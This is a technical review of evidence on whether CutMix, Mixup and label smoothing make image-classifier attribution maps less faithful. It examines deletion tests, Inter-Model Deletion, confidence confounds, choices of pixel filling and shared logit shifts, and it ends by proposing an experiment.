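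The attribution method must also respond to what the network relies on, not just to object outlines. BAM can test this if the experimenter trains the networks with and without CutMix and repeats the removal check on each. If both conditions hold, a map that fails to highlight the boat is probably wrong. But by then the experimenter has measured how much the boat and the water matter, and can compare the map with those measurements directly, without using the box.

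## Testing faithfulness by deleting pixels

A deletion test directly checks whether an attribution map matches the image regions the model relies on. It removes regions in the order the map ranks them and records the class score after each removal. Won and colleagues ran such a test on networks trained with and without CutMix, and their results are the most direct evidence that CutMix makes attribution maps less faithful.

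### Two orders of deletion

Won and colleagues divide each ImageNet photograph into squares of 7 by 7 pixels, or 1,024 squares in a 224-by-224 image. They average the map's values in each square, then replace the squares one by one with a constant, such as the average pixel value, which looks grey.

A smaller example shows how the order of deletion matters. Suppose a photograph has four regions, and a classifier's "boat" score is the sum of 0.4 for the hull, 0.3 for the sail, 0.2 for the water and 0.1 for the sky. The attribution map gives exactly these values, so it is perfectly faithful.

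| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average over the four removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Least relevant first | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Random order (mean) | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 |

With a good map, deleting the most relevant regions first makes the score drop early, so a low average is better. A high average is better when the least relevant regions are deleted first, because a good map then keeps the score up for as long as possible. A map that ranked the regions in exactly the reverse order would average 0.50 on the first test and 0.25 on the second, the worst possible result on both.

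Won and colleagues remove the least relevant squares first, citing earlier work which found that the region whose removal lowers the score fastest is not necessarily important. Their order penalises a map for marking an important region as unimportant, because the score then drops too soon. As *READ* (2026) points out, it also leaves the same regions visible as an insertion test, which starts with an empty image and restores the most relevant regions first. Restoring the top 30% gives the same picture as removing the bottom 70%.

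### Why a robust network scores higher

The test works well for comparing two maps of one network, but comparing two networks is harder because some tolerate missing regions better than others, regardless of the map. For example, CutMix networks did well in the occlusion tests by Yun and colleagues, so their scores may stay high during deletion even if the map is poor.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, show how easily training can change this tolerance. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with one random patch blanked out in half of the training images. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 41.94% to 53.97% on test images with the most damaging of 16 patches blanked out, but by less than a percentage point on intact images. The Grad-CAM maps hardly changed. The old and new maps differed by 0.047 on average, compared with 0.193 between the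 maps of a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. A deletion score could therefore rise a good deal without any real change in the maps.

To measure the tolerance itself, Won and colleagues also deleted squares in random order, averaging over five random orders per image. A random order uses no information from a map. These are their results on ImageNet, averaged over five attribution methods:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Least relevant first | Random order | Difference |
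|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.14 | 16.00 | 52.14 |
| Mixup | 68.45 | 18.69 | 49.76 |
| CutMix | 65.39 | 19.23 | 46.16 |
| SaliencyMix | 66.30 | 20.49 | 45.81 |
| RecursiveMix | 73.79 | 21.16 | 52.63 |
| PixMix | 76.08 | 27.22 | 48.86 |

All five networks trained with augmented images do better than the ordinary network under random deletion. Won and colleagues report a correlation of 0.869 between the first two columns on ImageNet, and 0.512 between the corresponding scores on CIFAR-10. They take this as a sign that the ordinary deletion score largely reflects robustness to occlusion.

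The correlation of 0.869 depends on a misprint. The paper gives the ordinary network's average as 63.14, but the five scores in the same row (73.56, 74.76, 69.39, 60.36 and 62.61) average 68.14. Recalculating the correlation from the six networks' averages gives 0.869 only with the wrong figure. The corrected figure lowers it to about 0.75, and leaving out PixMix as well lowers it to about 0.33. Six networks are too few to establish such a correlation. The case for treating robustness as a confound is still good, but it rests more on the random-order scores and on experiments like the one by Hesse and colleagues.

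The misprint also exaggerates the example that Won and colleagues use to show the danger of the ordinary test. With the misprinted 63.14, Mixup leads the ordinary network by 5.31 points, which would suggest that its maps are much more faithful. With the correct 68.14, it leads by only 0.31 points. The misprint also makes CutMix appear 2.25 points ahead of the ordinary network when it is 2.75 points behind.

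### Inter-Model Deletion

The measure that Won and colleagues propose, Inter-Model Deletion, assumes that the least-relevant-first score is the sum of a part due to the map and a part due to robustness. Random deletion measures the second part alone, so subtracting it should leave the first:

$$\text{IMD} = \int_0^1 \left[ f\!\left(x_{\text{least}}^{(q)}\right) - f\!\left(x_{\text{random}}^{(q)}\right) \right] dq$$

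Here $f$ is the model's score for the class, and $x^{(q)}$ is the image after deleting a share $q$ of its squares in one of the two orders. The integral is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second.

Subtracting the random-order score from the map-order score gives 65.39 − 19.23 = 46.16 for CutMix on ImageNet and 68.14 − 16.00 = 52.14 for the ordinary network. (The published figure for the ordinary network is 52.13 because of rounding, so the misprint did not affect it.) CutMix is about 6 points lower, of which 2.75 come from its lower score in the map's order and 3.23 from its higher score in random order. More than half of its apparent loss of faithfulness therefore comes from subtracting its greater robustness.

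The drop appears under all five attribution methods and on both datasets. Each cell gives the ordinary network's result first and the CutMix network's second. The CIFAR-10 network is a MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network.

| Attribution method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 57.55 → 49.16 | 27.87 → 14.32 |
| Information-bottleneck attribution | 58.75 → 51.93 | 20.17 → 9.47 |
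| SmoothGrad | 53.38 → 48.44 | 32.39 → 18.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 44.35 → 41.46 | 32.00 → 21.02 |
| Guided backpropagation | 46.60 → 39.81 | 25.21 → 14.73 |
| Average | 52.13 → 46.16 | 27.53 → 15.69 |

This result is more consistent across methods than the localisation result, where guided backpropagation caused more than half of the drop. Here it accounts for 23% of the ImageNet total, close to the 20% expected if all methods dropped equally. Integrated Gradients has the smallest drop on ImageNet, and all of it comes from the subtraction. Before it, the score for deleting pixels in the map's order rose slightly with CutMix, from 60.36 to 60.69.

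Even the smallest drop on ImageNet is more than five times its standard error. But, as with the energy scores, the comparison uses only one network per training method.

Mixing images does not always lower the score. RecursiveMix, which extends CutMix, scored half a point higher than the ordinary network, but Won and colleagues found that the difference was not significant. On the vision transformer, horizontal TokenMixup lowered the average from 34.30 to 32.24, and vertical TokenMixup lowered it to 33.51. Most of the horizontal drop came from Grad-CAM, whose score fell from 33.73 to 25.33, while SmoothGrad's score rose by almost a point.

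Training can also make maps worse by disrupting something the attribution method relies on. In *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images with random noise and altered brightness, and SmoothGrad's maps got visibly worse. They suggest that the network had learned to ignore the noise that SmoothGrad adds. They show the worse maps only in example images. CutMix doesn't add noise, so their explanation may not apply to it.

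### How lower confidence shrinks the gap

On any network, Inter-Model Deletion gives a score of zero to a map that ranks squares at random, because such a map does no better than random deletion. But a perfect map's score varies between networks, partly because some networks are more confident than others.

Mixed labels teach a network to give lower probabilities. Suppose we take a network and multiply all its probabilities for the right class by 0.8, changing nothing else:

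| | Original network | Less confident network |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the intact image | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Average, least relevant first | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Average, random order | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Inter-Model Deletion | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The same, divided by the intact score | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The maps rank the squares identically and are equally faithful, yet the score falls by a fifth. Dividing by the intact score would correct this, but the paper's formula doesn't do so, and Won and colleagues elsewhere describe the scores as probabilities. They also mention earlier studies that found that Mixup and CutMix alter confidence, but don't connect this with their measure. Hesse and colleagues warn that a change in calibration (how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy) can by itself change a deletion score.

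Other researchers do normalise. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) divides deletion scores by the confidence on the full image, and *Saliency-R1* (2026) rescales the output so that the scale runs from the value for a blank image to the value for the original.

Suppose the ordinary ImageNet network gave the right class 95% on average for intact images. Lower confidence would explain the CutMix network's result if that network gave the right class about 84%, because dividing each network's score by its confidence would then remove the difference. That is quite possible after training on mixed labels. On CIFAR-10, the CutMix network would have to give about 54% compared with the ordinary network's 95%, which would be surprising for a network with 93% accuracy.

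Some of the results also don't fit a simple multiplication, which would lower the random-order score and reduce the scores of all five attribution methods by the same proportion. CutMix raised the random-order score from 16.00 to 19.23, and on ImageNet the drop across attribution methods ranges from 6.5% for Integrated Gradients to 14.6% for Grad-CAM. PixMix keeps one-hot labels and still scored 3 points below the ordinary network, so label mixing can't have caused that drop. RecursiveMix mixes labels but had no drop.

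A more realistic change in confidence fits some of these results better. Suppose there are only two classes, and halfway through the deletion the right class leads by 4 logits when pixels are deleted in the map's order and trails by 4 when they are deleted in random order. Softmax gives the right class probabilities of 98% and 2%, a difference of 96 points. If training halves every logit, the probabilities become 88% and 12%, and the difference shrinks to 76 points. The network still makes the same predictions and relies on the same regions, but its score has fallen in the map's order and risen in random order. CutMix produced the same pattern on both datasets.

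So the higher random-order score doesn't rule out the confidence explanation, though it looks like the best argument against it. A better check would be to record at each step whether the network's top prediction is still right, because halving the logits can't change that. Won and colleagues report only areas between score curves. They found that label smoothing, which lowers confidence without mixing any images, also reduces Inter-Model Deletion, but softer labels could be either damaging the maps or distorting the measure.

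### The penalty for using more of the object

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason why perfect maps can get different scores. The paper studies language models, but its argument applies to any deletion test. One of its toy models has the same weights as the boat classifier described earlier. Another gets 0.7 of its score from one feature, 0.2 from a second, 0.1 from a third and nothing from the fourth. Both models have perfect maps, but the map for the model that relies mostly on a single feature scores better in both orders of deletion.

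Subtracting a random-order score does not help. The table below adds a third model from the same paper, one with redundant evidence. In the boat example, this model gets 0.7 if the hull or the sail is visible, and 0.3 if the water or the sky is visible. The least-relevant-first scores follow from the paper's figures, and the random-order scores from its formulas.

| How the model uses the four regions | Least relevant first | Random order | Difference |
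|---|---|---|---|
| Relies mostly on one | 0.65 | 0.375 | 0.275 |
| Spreads its reliance over all four | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Has redundant evidence | 0.675 | 0.583 | 0.092 |

The redundant model is the most robust to random deletion, and it gets the lowest score after subtraction even though every model in the table has the best possible ranking of its regions. In these models, deleting regions can't raise the score above its value on the intact image, so a map can improve less on random deletion when the network already does well under it.

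This matters for CutMix because it is meant to make networks use more parts of an object. If it succeeds, its Inter-Model Deletion score should fall even if the maps remain faithful. The evidence that CutMix has this effect is mixed, so it isn't clear how much of the 6-point drop it explains, but the drop alone can't show that the maps are worse.

Edin and colleagues propose rescaling a map's score between the lowest and highest scores that any ranking could achieve for the same model and input. A perfect ranking then gets the best possible score on every model. They tested this correction on twelve language models. In one comparison, the average upper limit was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect for the first and rather poor for the second. The correction often changed which model scored as more faithful, but seldom changed the order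 of attribution methods within a model.

Trying every ranking is only possible for very short inputs. Edin and colleagues therefore use a search that keeps a few promising rankings, usually five, at each step. The number of network runs it needs grows with the square of the number of regions. With 1,024 squares, it would need about 5 million runs per image. A coarser grid of 49 squares would need about 12,000, which would be feasible for a few hundred photographs.

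Redundant evidence raises a further problem. A CutMix network might recognise a dog by its face in the intact photograph and by its legs once the face has been removed. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes insertion scores that stay high even when the internal features that supported the original prediction no longer support it. In such cases, a good score shows that the highlighted regions are enough for the prediction, but the network may be reaching it in a different way.

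### Grey squares and other fillings

A photograph with hundreds of grey squares also looks unlike anything in the training set. *EvalAttAI* (2023), a study of maps from robust and non-robust models, notes that replaced pixels create sharp contrasts that the model never learned to process. The score may therefore drop because of the squares rather than the missing content.

The ordinary network's random-order score of 16 suggests this reaction is strong. A network would get the same score if it stayed fully certain until 16% of the squares were deleted and then dropped to zero. Luo and colleagues observe that people can still recognise objects with 80% of the pixels missing.

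CutMix networks have seen many straight-edged patches in training, so the deleted squares may disturb them less. Subtraction would remove this advantage only if it were equally large in both orders of deletion, which is doubtful because random deletion creates many more edges. It scatters squares over the whole image from the start. Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so deleting the least relevant squares first greys out large connected areas and usually leaves the most relevant region whole until late.

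Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much it matters what replaces the deleted pixels. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and filled the deleted pixels with single values, noise, local averages or altered frequencies. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first, the ranking of the methods depended heavily on which filling they used.

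They also prove that this happens in a linear model, where each pixel contributes its value times a weight. Setting a pixel to zero removes its whole contribution, so maps that multiply value by weight, as Integrated Gradients does, perform best. Adding noise changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad perform best. Both sets of maps describe the model correctly, but the first shows how much each pixel contributes to the output, while the second shows how sensitive the output is to changes in that pixel.

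Insertion gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike those the network was trained on. Inter-Model Deletion has the same weakness because it removes the least relevant squares first, which produces the same images as insertion. None of the existing fillings Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information and kept the images close to natural ones.

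In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (September 2026) show how strongly the filling affects a comparison with random deletion. They examined a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches in four ways, including *attention masking*, which excludes a patch from the transformer's calculations instead of painting over it. They removed the most relevant patches first, so lower scores are better.

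| Order of removal | Black patches | White patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM beats random order by only 0.008 with black patches but by 0.176 with attention masking, even though the network and maps are the same. The gap between map-guided and random deletion therefore depends on the filling as well as the maps, so a small gap alone doesn't show that the maps are nearly worthless. The differences between the two attribution methods are well within the margins of error. Attention masking is not available for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, so it can't settle the ImageNet comparison.

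Poolpol and colleagues describe a second pitfall, which is comparing maps that explain a particular class with maps that are the same for every class, such as those based only on a transformer's attention. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all classes to make the comparison fair, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475 under attention masking. Rankings also changed with the range of the test. Grad-CAM did best on insertion, whereas gradient attention rollout did best over the first 30% of deletion. The study used one classifier with only 57% accuracy, so its rankings may not hold elsewhere, but these pitfalls can arise in any deletion test.

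In some images, deleting pixels at random can do more damage than deletion guided by a map. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports this for a classifier of plant diseases. Removing the pixels ranked most relevant first gave average scores of 0.356 and 0.340 for two versions of Grad-CAM, compared with 0.225 for random removal, although a good map should score lower than random removal. The paper attributes this to the leaf filling most of the frame and showing signs of disease all over, so the network can still recognise the disease after losing one compact region. A network that uses more of an object may resist this kind of deletion for the same reason.

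### Comparing ranks instead of score drops

Hesse and colleagues designed a deletion test for comparing networks. They divide each photograph into 16 patches, delete one at a time and record how far the logit falls. They then compute the rank correlation between these drops and the attribution in each patch. A map that ranks the patches in the same order as the drops scores 1. Halving all the logits would halve the drops but leave their order unchanged, so this kind of loss of confidence can't lower the score.

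Each network is first fine-tuned on images with one patch missing, so that blank patches are no longer unlike its training data. The ranking of attribution methods is then almost the same whether the patches are filled with black, noise or a blurred copy, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. The best general-purpose method on a ResNet-50, a version of Integrated Gradients, scored only 0.25.

This test would avoid two of the main objections to Inter-Model Deletion, but it would not suit CutMix perfectly. Fine-tuning both networks on missing patches could erase part of the difference the test is meant to measure. Deleting one patch at a time also reveals little about redundant evidence. If a network can recognise a boat from the hull or the sail alone, removing either barely changes the logit, so the ranking of the patches depends on very small differences.

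### Accuracy and faithfulness

CutMix makes networks more accurate, and higher accuracy might itself affect how well attribution methods explain them. Across the network designs that Hesse and colleagues compared, the best faithfulness score tended to fall as accuracy rose. Deeper ResNets, for example, were more accurate but harder to explain.

In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of convolutional network on each of three sets of 80 ImageNet classes. They saved each network at ten stages of training, which gave 90 model states with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. They then measured the correlation between the heat Grad-CAM assigned to features and the change in the prediction after removing those features. This correlation showed no consistent trend with accuracy in any of the three architectures.

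Faithfulness did improve with accuracy on two other measures for CRAFT, a different kind of explanation that describes a prediction in terms of recurring visual concepts. CRAFT's scores rose during training for ResNet-50 and the more recent ConvNeXt-Tiny, but not for VGG16. The 90 states come from only nine training runs, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 separate networks would be.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because one compares finished networks of different designs and the other compares stages of training. Among the six ImageNet networks that Won and colleagues tested, the most accurate, RecursiveMix, has the highest Inter-Model Deletion score, and the least accurate, the ordinary network, has the second highest, by a small margin. So CutMix's higher accuracy is not in itself a reason to expect its maps to be more or less faithful.

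## Whether mixed images, mixed labels or the loss changes the maps

CutMix changes both the training images and their labels, and the network then learns from them through a softmax loss, which can also affect heatmaps. Any of these could have caused the lower deletion scores. Dorneles and colleagues found few studies of how augmentation affects explanations. One of these, by Won and colleagues, includes an experiment that separates image mixing from label mixing, but for Mixup rather than CutMix.

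### Mixup taken apart

Won and colleagues trained two partial versions of Mixup. In the images-only version, the network sees two blended photographs, but the label is one-hot for whichever photograph contributes more. In the labels-only version, it sees one whole photograph, but the label still gives some weight to a second class that isn't in the picture. These are the Inter-Model Deletion scores on ImageNet, averaged over five attribution methods:

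| | One-hot labels | Mixed labels | Effect of mixing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 52.13 (ordinary) | 45.66 (labels only) | −6.47 |
| Blended photographs | 51.11 (images only) | 49.76 (full Mixup) | −1.35 |
| Effect of blending images | −1.02 | +4.10 | |

Mixing the labels lowers the score whether or not the images are blended. Blending the images lowers it slightly when the labels are one-hot but raises it when they are mixed. Won and colleagues conclude that the lower scores come mostly from mixing the labels.

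On CIFAR-10, the labels still matter more, but blending images also does clear harm. Mixing labels lowers the score by 14.10 points with whole images and by 6.80 with blended ones. Blending images lowers it by 8.58 points with one-hot labels, nearly a third of the ordinary network's score, and by 1.28 with mixed labels.

Won and colleagues expected both partial versions to do worse than full Mixup, because the label no longer matches the image. On ImageNet only the labels-only version did worse, and the network's lower confidence may be the reason. A whole photograph gives no clue to the second class in its label, so the network can only spread some probability across the other classes. If the mixing ratio is uniformly distributed, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the larger share of the label averages 75%, and the loss is lowest when the network gives the right class a probability of about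 75% on every photograph. A network trained with full Mixup receives both images, so it can be less confident on blended images and more confident on ordinary ones. This would raise its deletion score even if its maps were no better. However, the labels-only version scored higher than full Mixup on CIFAR-10 (13.43 against 12.15), which doesn't fit this explanation.

*On Mixup Training* (2019), a study of whether networks are as accurate as they are confident, describes the same images-only version. Blending images without mixing labels did not improve calibration as full Mixup did. So the mixed labels restrain the network's confidence, and they also lower the deletion score most. Since a less confident network can get a lower deletion score with identical maps, testing mixed images and mixed labels separately can't by itself show that mixed labels make maps less faithful.

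Won and colleagues never tested CutMix's mixed images and mixed labels separately, so applying the result to CutMix is an inference. Although both methods use the same label formula, CutMix scored lower than Mixup on ImageNet and higher on CIFAR-10. Unless these differences are due to chance (there was one network per method), the way the images are combined must matter too. The labels also work differently in CutMix, because they can reward the network for recognising background when a patch misses the object.

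### Softer labels without a second image

Label smoothing, which mixes no images, spreads a fraction $\alpha$ of the label evenly over all $C$ classes:

$$t_c = (1-\alpha)\,y_c + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

where $y_c$ is the one-hot label's entry for class $c$. With 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, the right class gets 0.5005 and every other class 0.0005. Won and colleagues trained networks at four levels of smoothing, with these results on ImageNet:

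| $\alpha$ | Label for the right class | Deletion score | Deletion score if only the scale changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 52.13 | 52.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 49.56 | 46.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 43.94 | 36.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 39.45 | 26.1 |

The last column multiplies the ordinary network's score by the label value for the correct class. This assumes that smoothing shrinks all the probabilities in that proportion and doesn't change the ranking of the squares. The measured scores fell by less than this calculation predicts, so lower confidence alone could explain the whole ImageNet drop.

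Labels-only Mixup fits into this series. If the mixing ratio is uniformly distributed, its labels average out over many passes to smoothed labels with $\alpha = 0.25$. Interpolating linearly between the scores for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.3$ gives 45.3 at $\alpha = 0.25$, and the labels-only network scored 45.66.

The CIFAR-10 results are more revealing. The average score fell from 27.53 to 22.42, 17.27 and 11.56 as smoothing increased, but the five attribution methods behaved very differently. This table shows how much of each method's deletion score remained at $\alpha = 0.5$:

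| Attribution method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 82% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 76% | 55% |
| Guided backpropagation | 60% | 56% |
| Information-bottleneck attribution | 79% | 38% |
| Grad-CAM | 79% | under 1% |
| Expected if only the scale changed | 50% | 55% |

On CIFAR-10, the three methods that score individual pixels kept almost exactly the share of their score that lower confidence predicts. They also came within about five percentage points of the prediction at the two milder levels of smoothing. Grad-CAM's score fell from 27.87 to 0.14, so its maps ranked the squares no better than chance. Lower confidence can't explain this drop, because all five methods were applied to the same network. The drop is the study's clearest sign that softer labels can damage a map and not just the measurement, though it comes from one small network and did not happen on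 ImageNet.

This pattern is much milder with CutMix on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM and information-bottleneck attribution kept 51% and 47% of their scores, while the three pixel methods kept between 58% and 66%. So some of the CutMix drop for the first two methods may be real.

### Energy scores under label smoothing

The energy score also fell with smoothing. This score is the share of a map's heat that lies inside the box, so multiplying the whole map by a constant doesn't change it. Smaller values alone therefore can't explain the drop, although they could explain a drop in the deletion score.

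| Energy score on ImageNet | $\alpha = 0$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five methods | 0.559 | 0.513 | 0.505 | 0.472 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.549 | 0.555 | 0.547 | 0.527 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.651 | 0.492 | 0.442 | 0.368 |
| Average without guided backpropagation | 0.536 | 0.519 | 0.521 | 0.498 |

Guided backpropagation accounts for 65% of the total drop at the highest level of smoothing. Most of the rest comes from information-bottleneck attribution, which fell from 0.637 to 0.534, while Grad-CAM barely changes. Information-bottleneck attribution balances the information it lets through against the classification loss, so a change in the model's confidence might change the width of the maps.

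The split Mixup networks gave similar results. Their average energy scores were 0.534 for images only, 0.506 for labels only and 0.489 for full Mixup. Excluding guided backpropagation, the averages were 0.520, 0.511 and 0.511, so there was little difference between mixing images and mixing labels. Softer labels evidently affect the modified gradients of guided backpropagation, but the energy scores provide little evidence that softer labels move Grad-CAM's heat off the object.

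### Two final layers with the same predictions

A map can also change when neither the network's confidence nor its reliance does. Gairola and colleagues trace this to the fact that softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding the same amount $\delta$ to all of them changes nothing:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c+\delta)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k+\delta)} = \frac{e^{\delta}\exp(S_c)}{e^{\delta}\sum_k \exp(S_k)} = P_c$$

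The amount can differ from image to image, as long as it is the same for all classes. A change to the final layer can produce exactly this kind of shift. Leaving out the bias, that layer computes each logit as $S_c = w_c \cdot a$, where $a$ is the list of averaged features and $w_c$ the weights for class $c$. Adding the same list of numbers $\Delta w$ to every class's weights gives

$$S'_c = (w_c + \Delta w)\cdot a = S_c + \Delta w \cdot a$$

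The extra term is the same for every class, so it plays the role of $\delta$. The new layer gives the same probabilities and the same cross-entropy loss on every image, and training has no way to prefer one layer over the other. But the class activation maps do change:

$$M'_c(x,y) = M_c(x,y) + \sum_j \Delta w_j\, f_j(x,y)$$

where $f_j$ is feature map $j$. Every class's map gains the same extra map, which can put heat anywhere the features allow.

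Suppose a picture shows a locomotive on the left and a dog on the right, and there are only these two classes. We add a shared map of −3 on the left and +5 on the right:

| | Heat on locomotive | Heat on dog | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, "locomotive" map | 4 | −2 | 2 | 0.73 |
| First layer, "dog" map | −3 | 4 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Second layer, "locomotive" map | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.73 |
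| Second layer, "dog" map | −6 | 9 | 3 | 0.27 |

All the positive heat for "locomotive" falls on the locomotive with the first layer, but three quarters of it falls on the dog with the second. Gairola and colleagues showed the effect on a real network with layer-wise relevance propagation. For the class "bighorn", two equivalent final layers scored 65.7% and 11.9% in the grid pointing game.

The two layers also give the same probabilities for every altered image, such as one with the dog covered, so reliance measured by changes in probability is identical for both. Training can therefore change a map, and even make it less faithful, without changing what the network relies on.

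Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, had already made this point more generally. Adding the same function of the image to all the logits changes their gradients but not the loss, whatever the function. They conclude that a single logit or its gradient is meaningless on its own, and they recommend that deletion tests record probabilities or accuracy instead of logits. The rank test by Hesse and colleagues uses logits, so a change in confidence doesn't affect it, but adding the same function to all the logits can.

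One remedy is to subtract the average of the maps for all classes from the map for one class, as Setpal and Liu (2026) do in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*. They use HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM whose values add up to the logit, and prove that the subtraction removes any map shared by all classes. In the example, the average map for the first layer is 0.5 on the locomotive and 1 on the dog, so the "locomotive" map becomes 3.5 on the locomotive and −3 on the dog. The second layer gives the same result.

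### Binary cross-entropy on frozen networks

Gairola and colleagues changed the loss to see whether this freedom matters in practice. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L = -\sum_c \left[t_c \log \sigma(S_c) + (1-t_c)\log(1-\sigma(S_c))\right]$$

where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns one logit into a probability without looking at the others. Suppose a photograph of a locomotive gets logits of 4 for "locomotive" and −3 for "dog". The binary loss is about 0.07. If we add 5 to both logits, it rises to about 2.13, because the network now gives "dog" a probability of 88%. The ordinary cross-entropy is about 0.001 in both cases. The binary loss therefore discourages the final layer from giving every class a high score for the same feature.

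They took ResNet-50 networks that others might use as a starting point, froze everything except the final layer, and trained that layer on ImageNet with one loss or the other. Three of the networks (MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO) had learned from images without labels, CLIP from images with captions, and one from ordinary class labels. These are the grid scores with layer-wise relevance propagation:

| Frozen network | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
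|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| Trained on class labels | 9% | 32% |

Accuracy hardly changed. With DINO, for example, it fell from 71.2% to 70.6%. Integrated Gradients and LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to altered copies of the image, also scored higher with the binary loss. Three attribution methods designed for vision transformers improved too, though two of them gained less than a point on the transformer trained with class labels.

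Grad-CAM is the main exception, because the binary loss did not consistently improve its grid score on the conventional networks trained without labels. With MoCo v2 and BYOL, the loss also made the maps more diffuse. Gairola and colleagues point to earlier work in which Grad-CAM highlighted background in such networks. But on the network trained with class labels, the closest case to the networks Won and colleagues tested, the binary loss raised Grad-CAM's grid score from 16% to 42%.

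The improvements in deletion tests were also less general. On conventional networks, the binary loss consistently improved results only for layer-wise relevance propagation, and results for the other methods were mixed. A large gain in the grid pointing game therefore doesn't guarantee more faithful maps. The grids may have differed between the two losses, since Gairola and colleagues built them from the images that each model classified most confidently.

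The higher grid scores fit the shared-shift explanation but don't prove it. The binary loss also trains the model to give each class a score below zero when its object is absent. Because the grid pointing game counts only positive attribution, this could raise the grid score even if the original final layer had no shared shift.

### Whether a shared shift could explain the CutMix results

There are good reasons to doubt that a shared shift caused the drop after CutMix. The gradients of the loss with respect to the logits (probability minus label entry) add up to zero across classes, because the probabilities and the labels each add up to 1. A plain gradient step therefore leaves the average of the class weights unchanged. *Weight decay*, a common addition to training, shrinks all weights a little at each step, which pulls this average towards zero, where the shared map is blank.

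This argument is an inference from the formulas, and it also holds for mixed labels because they too add up to 1. Won and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with gradient steps of this kind and weight decay, and the ImageNet networks also had weight decay. Gairola and colleagues trained their final layers without weight decay and used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, so the steps need not cancel. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) report in *DiffGradCAM* that subtracting the average logit of the other classes reproduces ordinary Grad-CAM maps on normally trained networks, as we would expect if the shared part is small.

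Information-bottleneck attribution depends on the classification rather than on a single logit, so a shift shared by all logits shouldn't affect it. Yet with CutMix its ImageNet deletion score fell about as far as those of the other methods, which is another reason to doubt that such a shift explains the drop.

Averaging the 1,000 class weight vectors in each of the released networks, ordinary and CutMix, would be an easy way to check this directly. If both averages are close to zero, a shared shift can't explain the difference between the networks' maps.

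The labels could still affect the maps in ways that differ between classes. According to Nauen and colleagues, who credit the point to an earlier method, Decoupled CutMix, a mixed label makes its two classes compete in the cross-entropy loss. On an image that is 74% dog and 26% cat, any probability the network adds to one class has to come from the others. The network might learn to treat evidence for a cat as evidence against a dog, though nobody has tested this. That would change the "dog" map in a way that subtracting an average doesn't undo.

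### An experiment on CutMix

The most useful next step would be to test CutMix's mixed images and mixed labels separately, as Won and colleagues did for Mixup. One network would train on spliced images with the one-hot label of the larger part, and another on whole images with CutMix's mixed labels. An ordinary network and a full CutMix network would serve as comparisons. Training each of the four at least three times would require at least twelve networks. CIFAR-10 would be a good place to start because training on it takes little compute and the drop was larger there.

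The experimenter would first measure, without a map, how much each network relies on the object and on its surroundings, by covering each separately in the same test photographs. They would record the class's logit minus the average logit of all classes, which cancels any shift shared by all the logits. Ranking the regions by how much covering them lowers this difference also removes the effect of a uniform change in confidence. The maps can then be compared with this ranking.

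The maps themselves should also be free of shared shifts. These can be removed by subtracting the average map or by computing the map from the softmax probability instead of the logit. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) found that using the softmax probability works with several attribution methods and with vision transformers. Some methods need small changes first, such as keeping the negative values that Grad-CAM normally discards.

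Finally, the experimenter would freeze each network and train new final layers on ordinary photographs with one-hot labels, once with each loss. The possible causes predict different results:

| Cause of the drop | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Lower confidence | The drop disappears when the test compares rankings |
| A shared shift | It disappears when the average map is subtracted |
| A final layer trained on mixed labels | It disappears with a new final layer trained on one-hot labels |
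| Features learned from spliced images | It remains with a new final layer and also appears in the images-only network |
| Features learned from mixed labels | It remains with a new final layer and also appears in the labels-only network |

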